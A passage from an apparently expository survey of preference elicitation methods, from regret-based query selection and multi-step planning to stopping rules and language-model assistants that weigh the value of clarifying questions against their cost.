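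The proof shows that a step of query iteration never makes a set worse, but the process can get stuck. If it starts with C and D, there is effectively only one answer, because C is never worse than D, and the set shrinks to a single flat, which can't serve as a question. To prevent this, Viappiani and Boutilier start with the option that has the highest expected utility, draw other utility functions at random, and add the best option for each if it has strictly higher utility under that function than every option already in the set.

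Both shortcuts are much faster than an exact search. The 2011 summary includes these computing times for finding one question:

| Method | 187 options | 506 options |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search using EPU | 30 minutes | 2 weeks |
| Exact search using EUS | 7 minutes | 2 days |
| Greedy algorithm | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Query iteration | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

Even query iteration must go through the whole list once for every possible answer, which is a problem with millions of products. Vendrov and colleagues get around this by letting the attributes vary continuously, as if every imaginable product were for sale. Their program adjusts the attributes of the products in the question in small steps that increase the estimated EVOI. It then uses the replacement step to exchange the imaginary products for real ones.

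With a million books, one version of this method took about 3 seconds to choose a set of five, compared with about 18 seconds for the greedy algorithm. In tests with 200,000 books, though, the first questions from the continuous methods were less valuable, with an EVOI of about 0.076, compared with 0.089 for the other methods.

### Simulated interviews

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) tested the regret-based methods on simulated users with randomly generated utility functions. The options came from an artificial list of 81 products, a database of 187 student rentals with ten attributes, a Boston housing dataset with 506 entries, and a set of configuration problems with more than 5,000 possible products on average. They compared the exact method, query iteration, and a greedy strategy that builds a set by repeatedly adding the option that gives the current set its largest regret. For pairs,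 this greedy strategy is the same as the current-solution strategy. Their baselines were random sets and a "top-k" method that shows the k options with the lowest individual maximum regret.

The exact method had a surprisingly small advantage. The two shortcuts came very close to it for pairs of rentals. In the configuration problems, the exact method was ahead for the first 30 questions, but the shortcuts then overtook it, which can happen because choosing the best next question doesn't guarantee the best series. The exact method was also slow, taking 277 seconds to choose a pair from the Boston dataset, compared with 2.8 for query iteration and 0.7 for the greedy strategy. The researchers conclude that the greedy strategy looks the most promising, since query iteration's sets were hardly any better.

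The set as a whole mattered more. With sets of three rentals, both shortcuts reduced minimax regret to zero in about 35 questions on average. The top-k method did no better than random sets for the first 35 questions and needed about 50 to reach zero. Users' actual loss from its recommendations was reasonably low, but proving this took many questions.

Showing users five rentals at a time instead of three reduced the number of questions needed to reach zero minimax regret from about 35 to about 20. The users' actual loss reached zero after about 10 questions instead of 25. But picking one rental out of five takes more thought than picking one out of three. Each answer yields four inequalities between utilities with sets of five and two with sets of three, so by that count users made slightly more comparisons with sets of five, about 80 compared with 70, to reach zero minimax regret.

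Thirty-five questions is a lot for someone looking for student accommodation. Vendrov and colleagues used far fewer in simulations with 1,682 films. Their better methods reduced average regret to a tenth of its initial value in five or six questions with pairs of films, and in three or four with sets of five. These methods started with a prior based on real users' ratings and didn't have to prove that nothing better was available. The data also differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the pattern in the bidding problem, where reaching the guarantee took several times as many questions as reaching the good recommendation.

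### Naming only a few attributes

All of this assumes that people can compare complete options, which is hard when the options are two cars with dozens of features or two films they haven't seen. Vendrov and colleagues therefore also study *partial comparison queries*, in which a person compares only a few attributes, such as "comedy or drama?", and assumes everything else is equal. If utility is additive, the unnamed attributes cancel out, so the answer depends only on the weights of the named ones.

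Asking only about rent and distance loses nothing when the tenant compares A and B, because the flats are the same size. But the choice between A and C depends on 0.4w₁ − 0.2w₂ + 0.1w₃, and leaving out size removes the last term. A tenant with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 prefers A to C as complete flats, but prefers C if the adviser mentions only cheapness and closeness.

The partial question is better here. Under the uniform prior, its EVOI is 0.089, compared with 0.074 for the complete comparison. The adviser needs to know how cheapness compares with closeness, and in the complete comparison C's smaller size also affects the answer, which makes it less informative about that tradeoff. No yes-or-no question, including this one, has a higher EVOI than "A or B?".

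Partial questions are harder for a program to choose because it has to decide which attributes to name as well as what to say about them. Vendrov and colleagues again use a continuous method. Each side of the comparison starts as a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each attribute. The program adjusts the numbers to increase EVOI minus a penalty, which pushes a fixed number of attributes towards 1 and the rest towards 0. The penalty starts small and grows by 10% at each step, so the numbers can vary more freely at first than they can later. After 100 steps, the program names the attributes with the highest numbers.

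They tried this on about 10,000 films described by 100 tags, such as "action", "weird" and "based on a book", and measured the EVOI of the first question. When each option had one tag, the method beat a greedy algorithm and, for small sets, came close to the highest possible EVOI. With larger sets and several tags per option, the greedy algorithm was better.

These were simulations, and some of the questions would be awkward to ask a real person. For example, one tag the program chose, "predictable", is highly informative about what people watch. But the researchers point out that people who like predictable films probably wouldn't describe their taste that way.

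### What people can answer

If people never made mistakes and found all questions equally easy, there would be no reason to ask a partial question, because some comparison of complete options would always be at least as useful. The only reason to ask partial questions is that people may find them easier or make fewer mistakes when answering them.

Questions that show only a few attributes at a time probably spare the user a lot of effort. In *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*, Liao, Lall and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people which attributes they considered when comparing cars, houses and basketball players. The lists had between 33 and 104 attributes, but more than 80% of the participants considered at most five. The researchers also cite evidence from market research that people choose less randomly when they see only some of the attributes at a time.

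Liao and colleagues' own method combines the two kinds of question. The program shows a person two real options, described by at most seven attributes, and she either picks one or says that none of these attributes matters to her. If none does, the program drops them all. When three of 100 attributes matter, 15 questions leave at most 21 candidates, and at most 17 more questions identify the three. The program then compares options only on those three. It never asks her to pick the important attributes from a list, which Liao and colleagues think is hard in the abstract. Someone may not know whether location matters more to her than floor area, yet easily choose between two particular houses.

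The method assumes that all the other attributes have a weight of exactly zero. A buyer who cares slightly about fifty minor features might say, when asked about any seven of them, that they don't matter, although all fifty together could change her choice. The first part of the interview is also closer to full-model elicitation, because it would establish that the tenant cares about size even if all the flats she might want were equally large.

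Partial questions have their own difficulties. "All else equal" makes no sense to a buyer who prefers red for a two-door car and blue for a four-door one, because she can't say which colour she prefers until she knows how many doors it has. People may also find it hard to ignore what they aren't told. A tenant who hears only that a flat is very cheap might reasonably wonder what is wrong with it. Asking about complete flats also has the advantage that she can rent the one she chooses.

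The kind of question people prefer seems to depend on how clearly they know what they want. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, showed 328 participants a series of conversations with a recommender system and asked which reply they would prefer. When the imagined customer had only a vague idea of what she wanted, most participants chose a question about attributes. As her wishes became more specific, more of them chose a question about particular items, and by the later stages most did. Only 21% thought questions about attributes would be enough in every situation, and only 25% thought the same of questions about items.

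Xia and colleagues also had people label about 2,000 points in conversations where the system needed to learn more about the customer's preferences. The labellers thought a mix of items and attributes was best in 47% of cases, items alone in 29% and attributes alone in 24%.

Both results are about which questions people like, and people might like questions that lead to worse recommendations. But the results agree with Braziunas and Boutilier's simulations, in which comparing small groups of attributes worked well for about ten questions and then became less effective. It makes sense to ask about small groups of attributes while the list is long and mostly irrelevant, and to ask people to compare complete options once only a few leading ones are left.

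A program that asks about both items and attributes has to decide when to switch between them, and it can no longer rely on each question doubling as a recommendation. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, a 2023 paper on this kind of system, notes that the best question is also the best recommendation when the question is about items alone. A question about an attribute such as "comedy" doesn't offer the person anything to buy, so it uses up a turn that the program could have spent on a recommendation.

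The recommender in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (2025) compares questions about items and questions about attributes by their EVOI. It asks the question with the highest EVOI, or makes a recommendation if that EVOI is below a threshold. Such a program will tend to favour questions about complete options unless it also subtracts a penalty for each attribute the person has to read and think about.

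## Planning several questions ahead and deciding when to stop

EVOI measures the value of only the next question, so an adviser who relies on it may ask nothing even when two questions together would be well worth asking.

Suppose the tenant is choosing between two new flats, F and G. F is worth 0.6 to her whatever her tastes. G is remote and expensive but has a garden and a workshop, so it is worth 1 to her if she wants both and 0 otherwise. The adviser thinks there is an even chance that she wants a garden and, independently, an even chance that she wants a workshop.

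G's expected utility is 0.25, so for now the adviser would recommend F. If the adviser asks about the garden and the tenant says no, F is right. If she says yes, G's expected utility rises to 0.5, still below F's 0.6. The adviser recommends F either way, so the question has an EVOI of 0, and so does the question about the workshop.

If the adviser knows both answers, the tenant gets G when she wants both features and F otherwise, which gives her an expected utility of

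¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.6 = 0.7

The two answers together are worth 0.1. The adviser asks the second question only if the first answer is yes, so the plan takes 1.5 questions on average. The plan is worthwhile if the burden of each question is less than 0.1/1.5, or about 0.067.

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that the value of information doesn't always have diminishing returns, because it may take several observations to justify a change of action. In this example, answering yes to the garden question raises the EVOI of the workshop question from 0 to 0.2.

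The adviser could avoid the problem by asking "F or G?", which is worth 0.1 by itself. If people can compare complete options without error, some question always has a positive EVOI while there is still something to gain. When the current recommendation might not be the best option, some rival might beat it, and asking the tenant to choose between the two has a positive EVOI because the adviser can switch if the tenant prefers the rival. The problem arises when a program can ask only about separate features or outcomes, or when each comparison is worth less than the effort of answering it.

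### Elicitation as a planning problem

A program can avoid this mistake by considering the questions it might ask next. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier treats the whole interview as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model for choosing a series of actions when the true state of the world is hidden. The hidden state here is the person's utility function, which never changes. The program keeps a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the person's possible utility functions. At each step, it can ask a question, which reduces the total reward and changes only the belief state, or make a decision, which ends the interview and earns a reward equal to the decision's expected utility. The model also allows for a fixed chance of a wrong answer.

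The value of a belief state P is the value of the best action available:

V(P) = max { maxₓ EU(x | P), max_q [ −c(q) + Σᵣ P(r | q) V(Pᵣ) ] }

Here c(q) is the cost of query q in units of utility, and Pᵣ is the belief state after answer r. (Boutilier also discounts later rewards, which we can ignore.) Unlike EVOI, this equation has V on the right-hand side, which allows for more questions after the answer.

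We can solve the example of F and G by working backwards. Once the tenant has said yes to the garden, asking about the workshop is worth 0.8 − c, where c is the cost of a question. If c is below 0.2, that beats recommending F. Asking about the garden at the start is then worth

½ × 0.6 + ½ × (0.8 − c) − c = 0.7 − 1.5c

which is more than 0.6 if c is below 0.067, as before.

Boutilier's example has seven outcomes, six of them arranged in a circle. The person loves two neighbouring outcomes in the circle, with utilities between 0.9 and 1, but gets at most 0.1 from each of the other four. Each of the six possible pairs is equally likely. The program can recommend one of six gambles, each with an even chance of two neighbouring outcomes, or the seventh outcome, which is safe and worth about 0.75. It can ask only whether a particular outcome's utility is above some threshold. If it learns that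 the person loves outcome 1, the best gamble is still worth only 0.725 on average. No single answer can change the recommendation, so a myopic program chooses the safe outcome without asking anything.

If her answers are accurate, two or three questions are enough to identify her pair, and the right gamble is then worth 0.95. The plan gains 0.2 and takes 2.67 questions on average. Boutilier deducts 0.02 per question in this problem, for an average total of 0.053, so the plan is clearly worthwhile. With the 0.08 he uses in another problem, the average deduction would be 0.213, and the program should take the safe outcome immediately.

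#### How Boutilier solves it

An exact solution isn't practical, because there are infinitely many possible utility functions and thresholds. Boutilier approximates the belief state by a weighted mixture of simple distributions. In his experiments, each of these is uniform, with a lower and an upper bound for every outcome's utility. For each outcome, a quadratic function estimates the value of asking about it, given the bounds and the threshold.

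The program learns these functions before any interviews. It repeatedly picks a belief state and a query, calculates the query's value from the equation above using its current estimates, and adjusts the function towards the result. It starts with cases where only one question is left, since it can calculate those exactly. During an interview, it only has to compare the estimates, which takes a few hundredths of a second.

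Training is much slower. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, it took more than three hours on a computer of the time. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each training step took almost eight times as long, or about 38 hours for the main phase. Each extra outcome adds two bounds to the belief state and another type of query. Each answer can also double the number of distributions in the mixture, so ten answers could turn one distribution into 1,024 unless the program discards or merges some. The prenatal-testing model had 108 outcomes, over five times as many as Boutilier's largest test. For larger problems, he suggests utility functions with fewer parameters, such as additive ones.

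The program generally asked few questions, but it often went in loops or asked nonsensical ones. In the seven-outcome problem, its estimates violated the equation by about 0.025 on average. That is more than the 0.02 cost of a question, so the estimates couldn't reliably show whether another question was worth asking.

Boutilier blames the crude approximation, but a mathematical error may also have contributed. The program values a question for a mixture by averaging its values for the separate distributions, and the paper includes a proof that this is exact. The proof is wrong because the program must make one decision for the whole mixture. For a mixture of the quarter of tenants who want both a garden and a workshop and the three quarters who don't, averaging gives ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0.6 = 0.7, as if the adviser already knew which group the tenant belonged to. Even a question about her favourite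 colour would then seem worth 0.1, so a program that makes this error could easily ask too many questions.

### Whether planning ahead helps in practice

Another approach is to plan during the interview, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. With 100 yes-or-no questions to choose from, there are 200³, or 8 million, sequences of three questions and answers.

In *Preference Construction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which samples sequences of questions and spends most of its time on the promising ones. In their simulations, this usually reduced uncertainty about a person's preferences more than rival methods, and its advantage grew as the number of questions rose from two to eight. But they were trying to learn the full preference model rather than improve a particular choice.

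*Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from planning ahead when predicting people's answers to survey questions. Their planner took the ten questions with the highest information gain and simulated three continuations of each. When they surveyed 10% of the group in each round, accuracy after four rounds was 48.5% with planning and 48.8% without. Planning helped somewhat with the people whose answers were hardest to predict, but not consistently.

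Ding and colleagues' theory is a reasonable argument against planning if the goal is information. It assumes that information gain has diminishing returns, in which case choosing one question at a time is nearly optimal. EVOI can have increasing returns, so their result has little bearing on decision-targeted elicitation. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) still lists as an open question whether planning beats one-step information gain when there is time for only a few questions.

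Huang, Acerbi and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making*, come closer to Boutilier's aim. They train a neural network on simulated series of queries and reward it for improving the final decision, including through queries that help only later. In one test, the network chose which past patients' records to consult before picking one of four treatments for a new patient. It made the right choice more often than the methods they compared it with. Like Boutilier's program, it does most of its computing in advance. It needs a lot of training data, and the researchers have to fix the number of queries before training. The same method could apply to preferences, though these experiments weren't about them.

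### Grouping preferences by decision

A program can also keep choosing one question at a time but measure progress differently. The question about the garden can't change the recommendation by itself, but it is useful because it might leave only one more thing to find out.

Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, measure this kind of progress with *decision regions*. The program starts with a list of hypotheses, in our case utility functions the person might have. Each possible decision has a region containing all the hypotheses for which that decision is good enough. Answers rule out hypotheses, and the program stops once all the remaining ones lie in one region, no matter how many there are or how much they differ in other ways.

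Suppose that one of the original four flats is good enough if it is within 0.06 of the tenant's best option. The difference between A and B is 0.6(w₁ − w₂), so A is good enough unless her weight on closeness exceeds her weight on cheapness by more than 0.1. B is good enough unless cheapness outweighs closeness by more than 0.1. Under the uniform prior, both flats are good enough for 19% of tenants. C and D are never good enough because they are always at least 0.1 behind the best flat.

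Overlapping regions make it harder to tell when to stop. Suppose one kind of tenant would be happy with flat X or Y, another with Y or Z, and a third with X or Z. Any two of these kinds have an acceptable flat in common, but no flat suits all three. If a program didn't know which kind of tenant it was dealing with and compared the possibilities only in pairs, it would wrongly conclude it could stop.

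#### Hyperedge Cutting

Javdani and colleagues deal with this by checking larger combinations. Their algorithm, *Hyperedge Cutting*, works as follows:

1. It puts hypotheses in the same group if they belong to exactly the same regions.
2. It lists every combination of k groups that don't all fit in one region. The same group can appear more than once in a combination. These combinations are the *hyperedges*.
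3. It gives each hyperedge a weight, which is the product of its groups' probabilities.
4. It asks the question that should remove the most weight on average. An answer removes weight by ruling out hypotheses, which makes their groups less probable.
5. It repeats step 4 until no weight is left.

The algorithm sets k to one more than the smaller of two numbers: the largest number of regions that any hypothesis belongs to, and the largest number of groups in any region. If the regions don't overlap, k is 2. In the example of X, Y and Z, it is 3. Javdani and colleagues prove that with this k, the weight reaches zero exactly when all the surviving hypotheses share a region.

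With F and G, there are four equally likely hypotheses about the features the tenant wants. G is right for one of them and F for the other three, so there is one hyperedge, with a weight of ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. If she says no to the garden, the weight falls to 0. If she says yes, two hypotheses remain, one in each region, and the weight falls to ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. On average, the question reduces the weight by 5/32, so the algorithm asks it even though its EVOI is zero.

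#### The guarantee

The weight does have diminishing returns. A question about the workshop removes 5/32 on average if it comes first, but only 1/16 after a yes about the garden. Javdani and colleagues use this property to compare their algorithm with the optimal policy, which is the plan that always reaches a suitable decision with the fewest questions on average. Their theorem is that Hyperedge Cutting needs at most

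k ln(1/p) + 1

times as many questions as the optimal policy, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis.

However, the proof relies on a theorem from Golovin and Krause's *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), and in 2017 Nan and Saligrama pointed out a flaw in that theorem's proof. Golovin and Krause responded with a weaker bound that squared the logarithmic factor. Harris and Nagarajan disproved the weaker bound in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) by constructing a small problem where it implied that choosing one step at a time was optimal, when doing so was at least 15% worse than the best plan.

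Hyperedge Cutting still has a guarantee, because Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, had already proved a different bound for the same kind of problem. Applying it here gives 4(k ln(1/p) + 1), four times the original figure. With 1,682 equally likely hypotheses and k = 3, the algorithm would need at most 93 times as many questions as the optimal policy. The bound limits how badly the algorithm can do, but it doesn't help predict the length of an interview.

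#### Finding a film

In their experiments, Javdani and colleagues used a public database of 1,682 films with ratings from 943 people. They grouped similar films into clusters and let each film belong to several. A simulated user had one film in mind and, when shown two others, picked the one more like it. The program had to find a cluster that was certain to contain the user's film. The table shows the average number of questions this took.

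| Method | 8 clusters, each film in 2 | 12 clusters, each film in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperedge Cutting | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Similar method for regions that don't overlap | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Ruling out as many films as possible | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| One-step EVOI | 10.3 | 8.8 |

If all the films were equally likely, identifying the exact one would take at least 10.7 yes-or-no questions on average, so accepting a suitable cluster saves a good many questions. Surprisingly, one-step EVOI did worse than choosing questions to rule out as many films as possible, a method that ignores the clusters. But this test counts the questions needed for certainty, whereas one-step EVOI chooses questions to make the next recommendation as good as possible. It might have produced a good recommendation earlier than the other methods, which these figures wouldn't show.

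In a second test, a robot had to locate a button by touch before pressing it. One-step EVOI did essentially as well as Hyperedge Cutting, probably because two or three touches were usually enough. Javdani and colleagues expect one-step EVOI to do worse than Hyperedge Cutting in longer tasks.

Hyperedge Cutting becomes slow when regions overlap a lot. In the film problem, its running time rose from 0.03 seconds with k = 2 to as much as two minutes with k = 5. *Adaptive Submodular Ranking and Routing* (Navidi, Kambadur and Nagarajan, 2016) gives an algorithm for the same problem that avoids this exponential growth and has its own guarantee. Hyperedge Cutting also assumes that every answer is correct, so one mistake could rule out the person's true preferences. *Near-optimal Bayesian active learning with correlated and noisy tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2017) presents a related method that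 tolerates errors and tests it on pairwise comparisons.

### When to stop asking

Decision regions are closely related to minimax regret. If "good enough" means within 0.06 of the best option, all the surviving hypotheses lie in one region exactly when some option has a maximum regret of 0.06 or less. If only the best option is good enough, the program has to prove that its recommendation is optimal.

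The table compares four stopping rules, assuming accurate answers. The last column applies them to F and G before the adviser has asked anything, with a loss limit of 0.15 and a penalty of 0.05 per question.

| Stop when | What the person can count on | F or G? |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation is proven optimal | No other option would be better for her | Ask, because G might be better |
| Worst-case regret is below the limit | She loses less than the limit | Ask, because she could lose 0.4 |
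| Expected loss is below the limit | People who give the same answers lose less than the limit on average | Recommend F, because the expected loss is 0.1 |
| Further questions are worth less than they cost | More questions wouldn't be worth her time, on average | Ask, because the plan gains 0.1 and costs 0.075 |

Proving that an option is optimal gives the strongest guarantee, but it can take many questions to settle a trivial difference, as it could with flats A and E. Stopping once worst-case regret falls below a set limit avoids this and still bounds the loss for every individual, whatever the prior. This rule can also prolong an interview, because the program may find a good option long before it can rule out a large loss, as in Wang and Boutilier's bidding problem.

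A limit on expected loss usually allows a shorter interview, but it gives each person a weaker guarantee. In the example, stopping immediately is right for three quarters of tenants, and the others lose 0.4 each. The average will also be wrong if the prior is unreasonable.

Of the four rules, only comparing value with cost takes the person's time into account, so in principle it makes the most sense. But the adviser has to consider whole plans, because an adviser using one-step EVOI would stop immediately in this example. Expected loss is an upper bound on what further questions could add, so if it is less than the cost of one question, no plan can be worthwhile. With F and G, the adviser can stop without planning if a question costs more than 0.1.

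The utility deducted for each question is hard to set, because somebody has to decide how much utility a minute of the person's attention is worth. Boutilier deducts 0.08, 0.02 and 0.01 in different problems, and in the seven-outcome example, the choice between 0.08 and 0.02 determines whether the program should ask anything.

Some programs, such as Wang and colleagues', stop after a fixed number of questions. The person then knows how long the interview will take, but has no assurance about how good the recommendation will be.

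For everyday purchases, weighing the value of another question against the effort of answering it seems sensible, since a mediocre choice does little harm and people can always leave. But in medical decisions, stopping when expected loss falls below a limit can leave an unusual patient with a large loss, as it did for one woman in the prenatal-testing experiment. An additional limit of 0.1 on worst-case regret would have kept her interview going, but it would also have lengthened the interviews of many women whose recommendations were already good.

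## AI assistants that ask before they act

All the methods described so far need someone to prepare the problem. The adviser starts with a list of flats, a score for each flat on each attribute, and questions whose answers translate directly into limits on the weights. A tenant who types "find me a flat near work, not too expensive" into an AI assistant provides none of this, but the assistant still has to decide whether to act or ask a question first.

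EVOI needs a set of possibilities for what the person wants, a probability for each one, a prediction of how she would answer each question, and a score for each action under each possibility. A language model can supply all of these in words. It replaces the set of weights W with a short list of written guesses, such as "she wants to pay as little rent as possible". It then rates how plausible each guess is, writes the answers she might give, and scores the assistant's possible actions under each guess.

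This makes the method much more widely applicable, but a list of five guesses may not include the right one, and no calculation over the list will show that it is missing. W, by contrast, always contains a person's true weights if her answers are accurate and her utility function is additive. The same model often writes the guesses, the answers and the grades, so a mistaken idea about what people want can affect every step.

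### Putting a price on each question

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of the older structure. Its program has a fixed list of actions and questions, and a language model estimates the probabilities before and after each possible answer. The program subtracts a fixed penalty from each question's EVOI and asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero.

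They tested it on four tasks:

- guessing which of 100 animals the user has in mind
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients
- predicting which of three flights a traveller would choose, given five earlier choices
- shopping online from requests with the details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt"

Correctly diagnosing a disease was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal, so in one comparison the program kept asking about a disease for several rounds after a rule based on the model's confidence would have stopped.

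That confidence rule was the strongest rival. It keeps asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold, and it can do about as well as EVOI, but only if someone tunes the threshold for each task and each question cost. Dong and colleagues report that their program matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions. The table shows the utility left after paying for questions when Gemini-2.5-Flash played the animal and disease games:

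| Cost per question | EVOI | Best tuned rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

In the last row, the best rival asks nothing and scores 0, while the EVOI program loses more by asking questions than it gains from the answers. With accurate probabilities, this shouldn't happen on average, because the program asks a question only if the answer's expected value exceeds the penalty for asking. The model probably overestimated how informative the answers would be. Dong and colleagues did find that its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

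Treating every question as equally disruptive is also crude, since questions bother people more when they are busy. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) suggest that an assistant consider the user's workload and attention when deciding what to do, with staying silent as one of the options.

### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, do without the fixed lists. Their program, REVOIR, works as follows when someone asks an ambiguous question:

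1. A language model reads the conversation and writes five different guesses about what the user wants. In later rounds it also sees its previous guesses, which it can keep or drop.
2. The model scores each guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits what the user has said. The program rescales the scores to sum to 1 and treats them as probabilities.
3. The model writes five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the answer the user would give if each guess were true, and updates the guesses and their probabilities.
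4. After each simulated answer, the model drafts the response it would then give and scores it against the updated guesses. The average score, minus the cost to the user of reading the question and replying, is the value of asking.
5. The model drafts and scores the response it would give now, which gives the value of acting. The program asks its best question if asking is worth more, and otherwise acts.

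Suppose the tenant tells an assistant that she is trying to save money and works in the city centre, and asks it to apply for flat A or flat B. The model has two guesses. The first, that she cares only about rent, gets a score of 9, and the second, that she cares only about her commute, gets a 6. Their probabilities are therefore 0.6 and 0.4. A is worth 0.9 to her under the first guess and 0.2 under the second, while B is worth 0.3 and 0.8. Applying for A immediately is worth

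0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

If the assistant first asks which matters more to her, it can apply for the right flat in either case, which is worth

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86

It should ask unless the question costs more than 0.24.

#### Corrections instead of questions

The assistant could instead draft an application for A and show it to the tenant before sending it. If she wants B, she can say so. She still gets the right flat, but there is only a 40% chance that she has to write anything. If answering a question or making a correction reduces the value to her by 0.05, asking first is worth 0.86 − 0.05 = 0.81 and drafting first is worth 0.86 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.84. Drafting is better, provided she reads the draft carefully and the assistant doesn't send it without her approval.

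REVOIR also makes this comparison, but only roughly. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the likeliest guess, which is 0.4 here. It then multiplies 0.4 by 0.86, the expected value after a correction, and adds the result to the 0.62 from applying for A. The total before costs is 0.96, which is more than either flat is worth under either guess, mainly because the 0.62 still includes A's value to a tenant who would have rejected it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues defend this shortcut by arguing that a rejected response is worth almost nothing. When a wrong response is partly useful, the shortcut will favour acting first.

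### Making breakfast for someone with hidden preferences

One test used ADAPT, a set of simulated household tasks in which an assistant prepares breakfast for someone whose preferences it doesn't know. A language model played this person in every case. The person might want non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of the person's preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies.

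The table shows the results for people the assistants had not encountered. ReAct, a common design for AI agents, alternates written reasoning with actions.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
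| REVOIR with examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 13 percentage points more of the preferences than the fine-tuned model and asked about a fifth as many questions, even though it had to ask them all before starting to cook, while the others could ask along the way. REVOIR was given other people's preference profiles as examples, which work like the prior in the prenatal-testing program. For familiar people, REVOIR scored 58.8% and the fine-tuned model 44.1%, but in that test REVOIR's examples included the profile of the person it was serving.

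It is less clear that REVOIR did well because it chose its questions by their value. ReAct asked about as many questions and scored far lower, so the number of questions doesn't explain the gap. How REVOIR recorded its guesses made a large difference. One version wrote six complete profiles of what the person might want. Another, which produced the REVOIR results in the table, listed 16 separate preferences, such as "prefers butter over oil", and gave each a probability. Without examples, the version with complete profiles satisfied only 33% to 36% of the preferences, no better than ReAct.

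Like an additive utility function, a short list of separate preferences can represent a very large number of combinations. The experiment didn't include a version that listed preferences separately but chose questions by information gain, so we can't tell how much EVOI contributed.

### Information gain and ordinary reasoning

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did make that comparison on a second task, which used ambiguous factual questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" The film has several versions, and the assistant has to work out which one the user means. One language model played the user and another graded the final answer from 0 to 1.

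They compared REVOIR with an otherwise identical program that values a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the guesses. The table shows each method's best result using Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. In the last two columns, the user could correct a wrong answer.

| Method | Questions | Correctness | Questions and corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
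| Majority vote of several ReAct runs | 5.6 | 0.564 | 6.5 | 0.568 |
| Information gain | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.6 | 0.569 |

Answering immediately scored 0.495, and a model that had the correct answer and only had to rephrase it scored 0.619. The methods that asked questions therefore had similar scores, and REVOIR was not the most accurate in either setting. The majority vote beat it when corrections weren't possible, but used more than three times as much computation.

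REVOIR's advantage is clearer in how little input it needed from users. When users could correct mistakes, it performed nearly as well as the information-gain program with about half as many questions and corrections. In one typical setting, allowing corrections reduced REVOIR's combined number of questions and corrections from 4.0 to 3.1 but increased the information-gain program's from 5.3 to 6.9. On GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model, the methods based on information gain were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

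Both programs in this test instructed the model, when it wrote its guesses, to merge any two interpretations that the same answer would satisfy. This resembles the way Hyperedge Cutting groups hypotheses by the decisions that suit them, and it removes much of the irrelevant uncertainty before either program chooses a question. Without that instruction, the information-gain program would probably have wasted more questions.

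Ordinary agents did not close the gap by reasoning longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the second-lowest level, the agent asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. The researchers suggest that the extra reasoning went into composing a better answer rather than working out whether the question needed clarifying.

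When asked about Santa, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions of the film instead of asking which one the user meant. With some reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. The grading did not penalise length, which favoured long answers, but listing several answers is often sensible. It works like a recommendation set, since the user can pick the answer she needs without explaining herself. An assistant that has to act, for example by applying for a flat or cooking breakfast, can't do this.

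#### How realistic the users were

The experiments tested REVOIR only with simulated users. The researchers also asked nine people to read logged conversations from the second task and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases. The people were more lenient, and would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Real users might therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulated user did.

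The researchers also ran a test with simulated users who brushed off one in five questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when corrections weren't possible. The test did not include users who gave clear but wrong answers.

### When one action suits every reading

If one action is acceptable under every remaining reading of a request, an assistant can take it without asking, just as an adviser can stop asking questions once an option is necessarily optimal. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognise such cases.

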